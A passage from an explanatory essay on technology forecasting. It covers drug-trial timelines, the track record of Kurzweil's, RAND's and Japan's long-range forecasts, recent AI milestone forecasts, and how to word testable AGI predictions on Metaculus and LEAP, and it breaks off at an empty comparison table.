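The whole path takes 129 months, or almost eleven years, and the design stage is 14% of that. Even if AI had designed rentosertib in an afternoon, approval would still take more than nine years. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that AI helps a great deal until there is a candidate, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic."

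The plan also assumes that the drug works. In the Phase 2 trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day breathed out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (July 2026), although people with this disease normally get worse. But that group had only 18 patients. The Phase 3 trial will give 320 people either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. Insilico Medicine (September 2026) announced the trial's first patient on 9 September. On the company's schedule, the first results are due three years and three months later, and approval four years after the first patient if everything goes well.

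金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点，英矽智能Rentosertib完成III期临床首例患者入组给药* (2026) ("'Fast' and 'Slow' in AI Drug-Making Become the Industry's Focus") reports that more than 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and that designing candidates faster hasn't raised the success rate to match. If AI doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, a large benefit even if no single medicine arrived sooner.

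### Can the slow steps get faster too?

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many. With such a drug, a trial like rentosertib's would need 80 patients instead of 320. At the planned rate, it could recruit them in under seven months, saving more than a year and a half. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. They approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

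A smaller trial also provides less information about safety. Suppose half the patients in each trial take the drug and none of them suffers some serious harm. The true risk of that harm could still be about 2% if 160 people took the drug, or about 7% if 40 did. People with a fatal lung disease might accept that uncertainty, but healthy people taking a drug against ageing probably wouldn't.

Some of the delay comes from recruiting patients, which has little to do with biology. Insilico expects to use about 50 hospitals and clinics, an average of one new patient per site every four months. Doubling the number of sites could in principle halve the 26 months of recruitment, so the date depends partly on money, as it does for molecular factories. AI could help here too by finding suitable patients. But ten new drugs for the same disease would compete for the same patients, and experts quoted by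 金融界 say the growing number of drug candidates is already straining laboratories and clinical research.

Kurzweil goes further than Amodei and expects simulated "digital trials" to replace human ones. But a simulation can include only the biology that a person or an AI already understands. Heckler's advisers didn't foresee how the AIDS virus would behave. In the gene therapy trials for the immune deficiency, the added gene landed near a cancer-causing gene in some patients' cells and switched it on, and a sixth child developed leukaemia fifteen years after the others. A better model might well have predicted the danger, but doctors could have trusted its prediction only after checking such models against many real patients.

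Better models could still help researchers choose drugs more likely to succeed, and this may matter more than replacing trials. Amodei thinks a radical transformation needs only "a few tries" at each problem, with researchers working on many problems at once. If a drug can be developed in about a year from start to finish, as he thinks possible for treatments that work very well, researchers could fit several tries into 5 to 10 years, compared with at most one at rentosertib's pace.

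The same calculation applies to Hassabis's forecast of "the next decade or so". In February 2026, the cancer drugs from Isomorphic Labs, where he is applying AI to drug discovery, were still in preclinical tests, and the company hoped to start human trials by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). If trials started then and the drugs moved as fast as rentosertib, regulators would approve them in 2035 or 2036. That is within his forecast, but it leaves no time for a second attempt if the first drugs fail. Hassabis said in a conversation at Stanford that his field had to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer" (McDowell, 2026).

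Insilico hopes eventually to treat ageing itself, and Zhavoronkov calls the lung disease a "gateway" to that goal. The disease is a practical choice because patients get worse quickly enough for a one-year trial to detect a benefit. The company will also study proteins in the patients' blood for signs that the drug might help with other conditions. In *The Arising*, Griffin (2026), a doctor, reports that rentosertib has already changed the readings on some ageing clocks, but still considers breathing and safety the decisive tests. Approval in 2030 would show that the drug treats scarred lungs, but researchers would still have to find out whether it helps anyone live longer.

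## How past forecasts turned out

In September 2030, anyone will be able to check whether regulators have approved rentosertib on schedule. Most older technology forecasts are much harder to score, because the scorer has to find what the forecaster wrote, decide what it means and how late is too late, and then compare it with what happened.

People who agree on what happened can still reach opposite verdicts on a vaguely worded forecast. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes and be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". This could count as one prediction or two. It is unclear whether an iPod worn on a sleeve is a personal computer, or whether a phone in a jacket pocket is embedded in the jacket. "Commonly" could mean that most people own such things or only that shops sell them.

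### Kurzweil and the volunteers

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked that prediction correct. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives another of his tallies, in which 102 of the same book's 108 predictions were entirely or essentially correct.

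Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted outsiders to judge the predictions, so for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people did so, each in a different random order. A second group assessed them separately through Youtopia, a website for volunteers.

| Graders | Right | Wrong | Partly right or undecided |
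|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Scoring rules explain some of the 44-point gap between Kurzweil and the first group. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, most of which were a year or more late, his figure falls to 78%. Leaving out the volunteers' undecided answers raises their figure to 48%. The remaining gap is about 30 points, though the comparison is rough because the graders divided the book differently.

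Much of the remaining gap probably comes from different readings of the predictions' wording. The volunteers could accept all of Kurzweil's facts and still mark him wrong if they understood a word differently. Kurzweil defended "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he got close to a dozen by including the printer on the desk. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" as soon as it is on sale, whatever it costs.

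Some of the gap may be about facts, since volunteers might not have heard of the newest products and Kurzweil might have overestimated how many people used them. Another reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many changed their minds, which would help separate ignorance from disagreement about what words mean. The two groups of outsiders also differed by 12 points, though neither had a reputation to protect.

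Kurzweil's leniency about dates is easier to defend. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 for a bet on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil argues that if one first passes in 2033, Kapor will win the money but Kurzweil's vision of the future will still have been essentially right, because Kapor really thinks it will take centuries, if it happens at all. This is a fair way to compare two views of the future, but it is less helpful to someone who needs the date. Kurzweil forecast a 20-petaflop supercomputer for 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012, which would make the wait about thirteen years instead of about ten.

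A forecaster can also raise their score by adding easy predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50%. Armstrong thinks that even a score of 30% is much better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions are, but nobody has worked out what score chance would produce.

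### Weather, genes and clever machines in 1964

The best-known early study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), covered both automation and biology. Gordon and Helmer surveyed 82 experts for RAND, dividing them into six panels that answered four questionnaires about two months apart. They sent each panel a summary of its answers, with the reasons people gave for unusual ones, and invited everyone to reconsider. This is the Delphi method, which replaces in-person debate with questionnaires and aims to stop persuasive or stubborn speakers from deciding the result.

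One forecast has held up well. The panel on scientific breakthroughs estimated when it would be feasible to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes. The median answer was 2000, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1990 to 2010. The first approved gene therapy trial began in 1990 and Europe approved its first product in 2012, so the estimate was good by almost any reading of "feasible". The panel made it two years before Tatum suggested using viruses to carry the genes.

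The median date for drugs that change people's personalities also shifted greatly between rounds, from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question along the way because they suspected that some experts disagreed only about what it meant. They thought the clearer wording had narrowed the range of answers, but they couldn't say why the median had moved 67 years. The panel's membership had also changed a little.

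The same panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" by 1975, with a middle range of 1972 to 1988. Luke Muehlhauser's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast with the same wording and dates as an example of one that nobody can score. Forecasters have never agreed on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

Forecasts can also lose precision when people summarise them. RAND's automation panel considered a machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests, and the question explicitly required it only to answer printed questions in English. Muehlhauser quotes another forecast from 1964, which looks like a summary of the panel's work, that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that was good only at IQ tests would count, which it clearly would under the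 panel's wording.

No overall hit rate seems to exist for the study's forecasts. Bauman's (2020) retrospective for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, gives only examples, which don't show whether the experts were usually right. The hits include artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. The misses include the control of gravity and a world population of 8 billion in 2100, a figure the population had nearly reached by 2020, at 7.8 billion.

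Muehlhauser hoped to learn from many such studies how far ahead people can forecast, but concluded that he could learn very little from them. Vague wording was one of seven reasons. Sometimes the forecast is precise but the records are poor. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources he had for checking it counted only people aged 15 and over, and the two sources disagreed substantially anyway.

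Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. RAND's panel on war did give probabilities, including a 10% chance of another major war within ten years. No such war came, but that outcome was likely whether the true chance was 1%, 10% or 30%. It takes many such forecasts to find out whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

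Muehlhauser's other reasons concern the design of the studies. Few compared the experts with a simple method, such as extending a trend, so nobody knows how hard the questions were. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because the organisers rarely planned to check the forecasts. It is also hard to tell why some forecasters did better than others, or whether old results apply to the questions people ask now.

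### What Japan's 70% includes

Almost nobody checks past forecasts, but Japan is the main exception. It has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971 on what science and technology will achieve over the next 30 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The table gives the percentages roughly 20 years after each survey, taken from 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

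| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the successes are partial, and "partly realised" can mean very little. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that the assessors judged partly realised more than five years earlier than forecast. One was practical gene therapy for many genetic diseases, which the experts had expected in 2016. The assessors counted it as partly realised at the end of 2009, when Europe had not yet approved any gene therapy. Another was an explanation of how individuals age, applied in anti-ageing treatment.

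A later check of 1,596 topics, mostly from the surveys that followed, again found that about 70% had come true fully or in part. The rules for that check, given in 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), allowed a topic with an unclear definition to count as partly realised if it had come true "to some extent".

The choice of topics also skews the first survey's result. NISTEP, the Japanese institute that now runs the surveys, checked 530 of the 644 topics. These were the topics due before 1991 and the later ones that had already come true, so a topic with a later date could only count as a success.

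More importantly for timelines, the 70% covers all realised topics, whether or not they arrived on time. Yokoo explains that the assessors didn't compare the forecast year with the actual one, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A technology forecast for 1985 that arrived in 2008 would count as realised.

The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%, but the kinds of topics also changed, so the fall doesn't show that experts got worse at forecasting. Almost a quarter of the topics in the first survey had short-term dates, compared with under 2% in the fifth. Topics in later surveys were also more often about widespread use, which is harder to judge than a first demonstration.

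Forecasts about computing did better than most. In Japan, a high share of forecast topics in information and communications were fully realised, while those in transport and energy did poorly. Albright (2002) found a similar pattern in American forecasts made in 1967 about the rest of the century. Fewer than half of all the forecasts were good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct. Albright argues that computing did better because it already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. AI has similar trends, but molecular manufacturing never had one and drug approvals still don't.

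### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. If that were true, the expected date would get one year later every year. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's forecasts slipped at roughly that rate between 2003 and 2008. Forecasts in Japan's surveys for preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body, did too.

| Survey | Forecast date for preventing metastasis | Years away |
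|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 | 14 |

(Three of the surveys have two dates because separate panels on medicine and life science both considered the topic.)

The survey's format may have encouraged this. The experts were looking 30 years ahead, and someone with no firm opinion might well choose a date near the middle. That would produce a predicted wait of about 15 years every time, regardless of research progress.

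The forecast wait for advanced AI has shrunk, contrary to the joke that it always stays the same. In surveys of AI researchers, the wait for HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The average wait on Metaculus shrank even faster. Kurzweil's wait has shrunk too, because he has kept to 2029 for the Turing test since at least 2002.

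Earlier predictions are harder to test. The usual source is a collection that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed in 2012. It can't show whether forecasters kept moving the date, because it pools predictions by different people. If one person said in 1970 that AI was 20 years off and another said the same in 2000, the first was wrong, but neither moved the date. Some predictions also have no date. Armstrong and Sotala have a separate category for plans, such as the claim that people could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it, and a plan of that kind fails only if somebody tries it.

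Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper also became known for reporting that AI experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, but this result came from a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) pointed out the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Sceptics could take the original result to mean that experts had no special knowledge of timing. The correction removes that reason to dismiss the experts, but it doesn't show that their predictions were accurate.

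### When the forecasts were too slow

Recently, most forecasters have expected AI milestones later than they arrived. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A single miss like this could be bad luck, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries.

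In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, about 28 years before the median date AI researchers had given for such a solution in the December 2024 survey. Todd, who joined the LEAP forecasting panel in 2025, had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He compared his and other people's forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
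|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

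Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but he still underestimated progress on both benchmarks. He gives two main reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%.

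These misses are correlated, because AI that improves faster than expected will beat forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all at once. A dozen such misses may be evidence of just one mistake, underestimating how long the fast trend would continue. But most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

The forecasters who expected the most progress were the most accurate. Todd found that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they said would take six months usually took six to 18. Lifland and colleagues judged in August 2026 that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They were grading their own scenario, as Kurzweil graded his own book, but they had published many of its figures in advance. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI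 company a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

At a steady 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, an event set in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between January and November 2028. The pace may change, because the scenario assumes that AI will speed up its own development, and progress so far can't show how strong that effect will become.

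### Does a good score support an AGI date?

A survey by the website AI Digest, analysed by Epoch AI, allows a more direct test because it asked the same people about 2025 and about human-level AI. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
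| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmark results well but did badly on the effects outside the laboratory. Part of their revenue error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date. But even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, which was still too low. They expected too little revenue and too much public concern, so they weren't simply too cautious about AI's effects.

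People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. This survey therefore gives no reason to prefer a forecaster's date for human-level AI because they scored well for 2025.

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. In Epoch AI's example, Erdil expected AGI much later than Lifland did, partly because he thought benchmarks were a poorer guide to it.

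A result should change an AGI forecast only if its likelihood depends on when AGI will arrive. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035, and thinks an AI is four times as likely to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. After the medal, the 25% should rise to 57%. But if the medal is equally likely either way, the chance should stay at 25%, however surprising the medal was.

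Accuracy on short-range questions may also be a poor guide to accuracy on long-range ones. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, covered events one to six months away. In an earlier study of political experts by Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed. If company leaders' AGI forecasts slip by the same factor as their six-month promises, the two to three years that Hassabis gave in October 2026 could turn out to be anywhere from two to nine.

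The recent results still count against some long timelines. Forecasters who expected AGI to be late because AI would stall on hard mathematics can no longer give that reason. Others expected AI to master the tests long before it could do most jobs. Their reason still stands, though the revenue figures are stronger evidence against it than the gold medal is.

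## How to state a forecast that can be tested

Forecasters could prevent many arguments about old forecasts by writing down in advance what would count as success. Nathan Benaich, for example, has predicted "AGI 2027". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), a web page where readers can vote on the report's nine predictions for the coming year, gives no definition, probability or test for this prediction and says only that the report will assess it in 2027.

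Benaich's team has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if partial hits are not counted. *The State of AI Report 2026*, the essay that launched the new edition, mentions three past predictions, all hits (Benaich, 2026).

Readers can check how a prediction was graded if it was precise. In 2021 the team predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the day, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the record holder, which had 2.44 billion. A year later the team counted this as a hit because a model with 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many, had scored 89.53%. Many readers would call that a miss, and they can argue the point because the team published the figures. According to Lee, the 2026 edition sets a stricter rule, under which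 a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them.

Nobody could check a grade for "AGI 2027" like this, because its chance of success depends so heavily on the missing definition.

| Meaning of "AGI" | Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' definition in *Nature* | Already here, in their view |
| "Weakly general" AI, as Metaculus defines it | A little over 50% |
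| General AI, as Metaculus defines it | Under 25% |
| AGI, as the LEAP panel defines it | Under 20%, and probably far under |

Even the date is unclear. The team publishes its predictions in October and grades them in the next edition, so if AGI arrived in November 2027, the prediction would come true just after the team had marked it wrong. The team could make the prediction testable by setting the deadline at 31 December 2027 and waiting until 2028 to grade it.

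### Two questions on Metaculus

Each question on the forecasting site Metaculus comes with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide its outcome. One long-running question asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) drops "weakly" and sets harder tests. Both questions require a single system to pass every test. Metaculus listed the dates below in the second half of 2026.

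| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences (Winograd schemas), and match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section | Do well on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems |
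| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from its instructions |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the probability | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak tests as already passed, with only the Atari game remaining. But he credited a different model with each pass (GPT-4.5 for the conversation, GPT-3 for the pronouns and GPT-4 for the SAT), and the question requires a single model to pass all four.

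Newer models are much more capable but may still not satisfy the rules. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is unlikely for any leading model and hard for outsiders to confirm. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so Metaculus's administrators had to infer its standard from transcripts of old contests, in which judges put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". A judge can also identify most chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they will lecture instead of answering.

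This may explain why the two dates have moved so differently. In October 2025 the median forecast was August 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI. The weak date had slipped to June 2028 in a copy of the Metaculus list from earlier in 2026, then returned to September 2027. Over the same period, the date for general AI moved three years earlier. AI improved enormously in that time, but the weak question now depends a good deal on whether anyone runs an Atari test and how Metaculus interprets its rules.

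Barnett's question has different weaknesses. Its tests are short, so an AI could pass them all and still be unable to do a job that takes months. The model car requirement also excludes an AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot. Traders in a tiny Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the tests being too easy. The market's creator will settle it by deciding whether the system that passes the tests feels like AGI, which is the kind of judgement that written criteria were meant to replace.

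Barnett also allowed for some judgement. A demonstration can settle the question, and so can a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts whom Barnett chooses.

### Asking a panel

LEAP relies on judgement from the start, because its AGI question is whether most of its panelists will ever agree that AGI exists. Its definition of AGI is much closer to what people care about than playing an Atari game is.

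A forecast of how people will vote is easy to misreport as the probability of an event. In its first survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

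A critic pointed out that a share of the votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to judge it rapid. The expert would answer 25% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of being the majority's choice. Similarly, a candidate who is sure to win 55% of the vote has a 100% chance of winning the election.

One of the Institute's researchers at first defended the figures as probabilities, arguing that forecasting a panel's verdict is an accepted way to handle questions that nobody can score directly. By early December 2025 the Institute had reworded the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

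In its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem by asking for the *probability* that more than half the panel will agree. The forecast can be tested only if someone holds that vote, but the Institute planned its surveys to run through 2028, and the experts' median date for AGI is 2050.

Panelists may also disagree about what AI can do on the day they vote. The "slow" scenario for 2030 included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The critic thought this scenario was already close to AGI, while some people told the researchers that AI had matched the scenario by 2025.

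### Narrow tests and broad ideas

An AI can pass a narrow test without causing the change people care about. GPT-6 Astra's best result on ARC-AGI-3 was almost perfect, but AGI Society notes that the test's makers warn against treating such a score as proof of AGI.

Even a forecast about a narrow test needs more detail than forecasters usually give. Astra scored far lower with the testers' standard software than with another setup. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A forecast that some AI would reach 90% by September 2026 would therefore have been right or wrong depending on the setup.

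A broad definition like LEAP's stays closer to the idea but leaves more room for dispute. No panelist can check every office occupation, so each would have to vote partly on impressions. Narrow wording, however, can be gamed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

One compromise is to fix a broad sample of work in advance and have people judge the results. For "AGI 2027", an independent organisation could collect 500 tasks from many office occupations and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Professionals in each field would judge the finished work without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it. The milestone could be a single AI system, on sale to the public, that meets their standard on 90% of the tasks at no more than five times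 the cost of hiring people to do them.

Some critics would still object that an AI might complete isolated tasks well and fail at a whole job, or that someone would have to decide what counts as an office occupation. But they could raise these objections before the result was known, when nobody could accuse them of changing the standard to suit it.

### Words for dates, odds and stages

The prediction also needs a probability, which some institutions express in words with fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "unlikely" for at most 33%. In its sixth assessment, it also defined "near-term" as 2021 to 2040, "mid-term" as 2041 to 2060 and "long-term" as 2081 to 2100.

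These periods are better than "soon" because they don't move forward each time someone repeats them. But they suit climate forecasts better than AI forecasts, because "AGI 2027" and Ord's median of 2038 both count as "near-term", and the years from 2061 to 2080 have no name.

The likelihood terms also cover wide ranges. "Likely" can mean 67% or 99%. A reader who doesn't know the definitions has to guess, as readers of Kent's intelligence estimates did. Someone who reads that AGI by 2027 is "unlikely" might imagine 5% when the writer means 30%.

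A forecast can be scored if it gives a numerical probability. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Benaich gave AGI a 60% chance and it did not arrive, the score would be 0.6², or 0.36. A forecast of 90% would score 0.81. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance always scores 0.25.

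Readers can learn little about a forecaster from one scored prediction, but they could learn a lot from 69. The State of AI team got 48% of its predictions right, which would be well calibrated if it had given each one even odds, and badly overconfident if it had given each a 90% chance. Because the team published no odds, readers can't judge its calibration.

NASA developed the scale of technology readiness levels to describe how mature a technology is. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, a component works in the laboratory, and at level 9 the complete system has worked in actual use. The scale would help readers of nanotechnology forecasts, since a tool that places carbon atoms might rate a 3 or 4 while the molecular factory as a whole rates much lower.

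But a readiness level doesn't include a date. Europe approved its first gene therapy 22 years after the first approved treatment trial began, while the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines took only nine months. So two technologies at the same stage of testing can have very different waits ahead.

### Adding the conditions

The prediction still has to state its conditions, such as Kokotajlo's assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a condition isn't met, the forecast is usually void.

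Conditions also make forecasts more useful to decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking how different investments or diplomatic agreements would change a timeline.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Suppose forecasters give AGI by 2030 a 70% chance if the government spends $100 billion on it, and a 30% chance otherwise. The spending might speed AGI up. But the government might spend that much only if AGI already looked near, and then the forecasts could differ by 40 points even if the money made no difference. To isolate the effect of the money, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of AGI by 2030 with and without the spending, assuming officials decided whether to spend it by tossing a coin.

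Forecasters also can't score both halves of such a pair, because only one condition will come true. A vague condition such as "unless there is a slowdown" gives a forecaster an easy excuse, because it could cover a new law, a shortage of chips or one company's decision to delay a release.

With a condition, the rewritten prediction is complete. The 60% is only an example, since Benaich has given no figure.

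> There is a 60% chance that, by 31 December 2027, one AI system on sale to the public will complete at least 90% of a sealed set of 500 office tasks to the standard of professionals in each field, for no more than five times what it costs to have people do the same work. The organisation that holds the tasks will publish the result by 31 March 2028. The forecast is void if the United States bans the sale of more capable AI systems before the deadline.

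This is 79 words longer than the original, and far less quotable.

### Questions that come due sooner

Forecasters who predict dates in the 2030s or later can also make predictions that others can score within a year or two. Another of Benaich's nine predictions is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model. This is directly relevant to AGI because learning from experience was the ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero.

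A short-term forecasting question can go out of date quickly. LEAP's survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, asked experts how long the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The question was still useful, because that result showed within three weeks that the experts' median was probably too low.

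Forecasters can also combine many small predictions into one measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated how fast each measurable trend was moving relative to the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which a preliminary update in July raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

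Lifland and Kokotajlo's result depends on how they combine the predictions. Grouping them by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. They preferred the grouped figure but published the others too, so readers can judge that choice.

Asking many precise questions used to be expensive because a team of superforecasters could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Anyone with a long-range prediction can therefore cheaply get odds on dozens of signs that should appear earlier if it is right. How well AI handles conditional questions is still unclear.

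### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues think governments should spend less effort predicting when AGI will arrive. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would matter enormously. Officials could likewise prepare for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years, and decide in advance which events would make them change course. One such event is AI automating more than half of AI research.

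They would also match each policy to its own evidence. Help for workers can follow observed job losses and other changes in the labour market, while safety measures should follow what AI systems can do. Investment in innovation should continue whatever the timeline.

This is good advice for anyone who can wait for a trigger, but some preparations take longer than the warning would last. Suppose a government needs five years to train enough AI inspectors. The Metaculus figures imply about a one in four chance that general AI is less than two years away, and a one in four chance that it is roughly ten or more years away. That range is more useful to the government than the median of 2030 because it shows the need for both an emergency plan and a permanent one.

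Scenarios can't entirely replace probabilities. Governments can't afford to prepare for everything, so they need at least rough odds to decide how to divide their money. Readers can also come to treat a vivid scenario as a forecast for a particular date, as happened with *AI 2027*.

### Comparing 2030 with 2050

Metaculus's median for general AI is November 2030, and LEAP's experts gave AGI a median of 2050. To make these forecasts comparable, the table gives LEAP's overall chances, which don't assume that AGI arrives this century. It gives the Metaculus forecast at the same levels, assuming that the chance rises steadily between the site's published dates.

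| Overall chance | Metaculus, general AI | LEAP experts, AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
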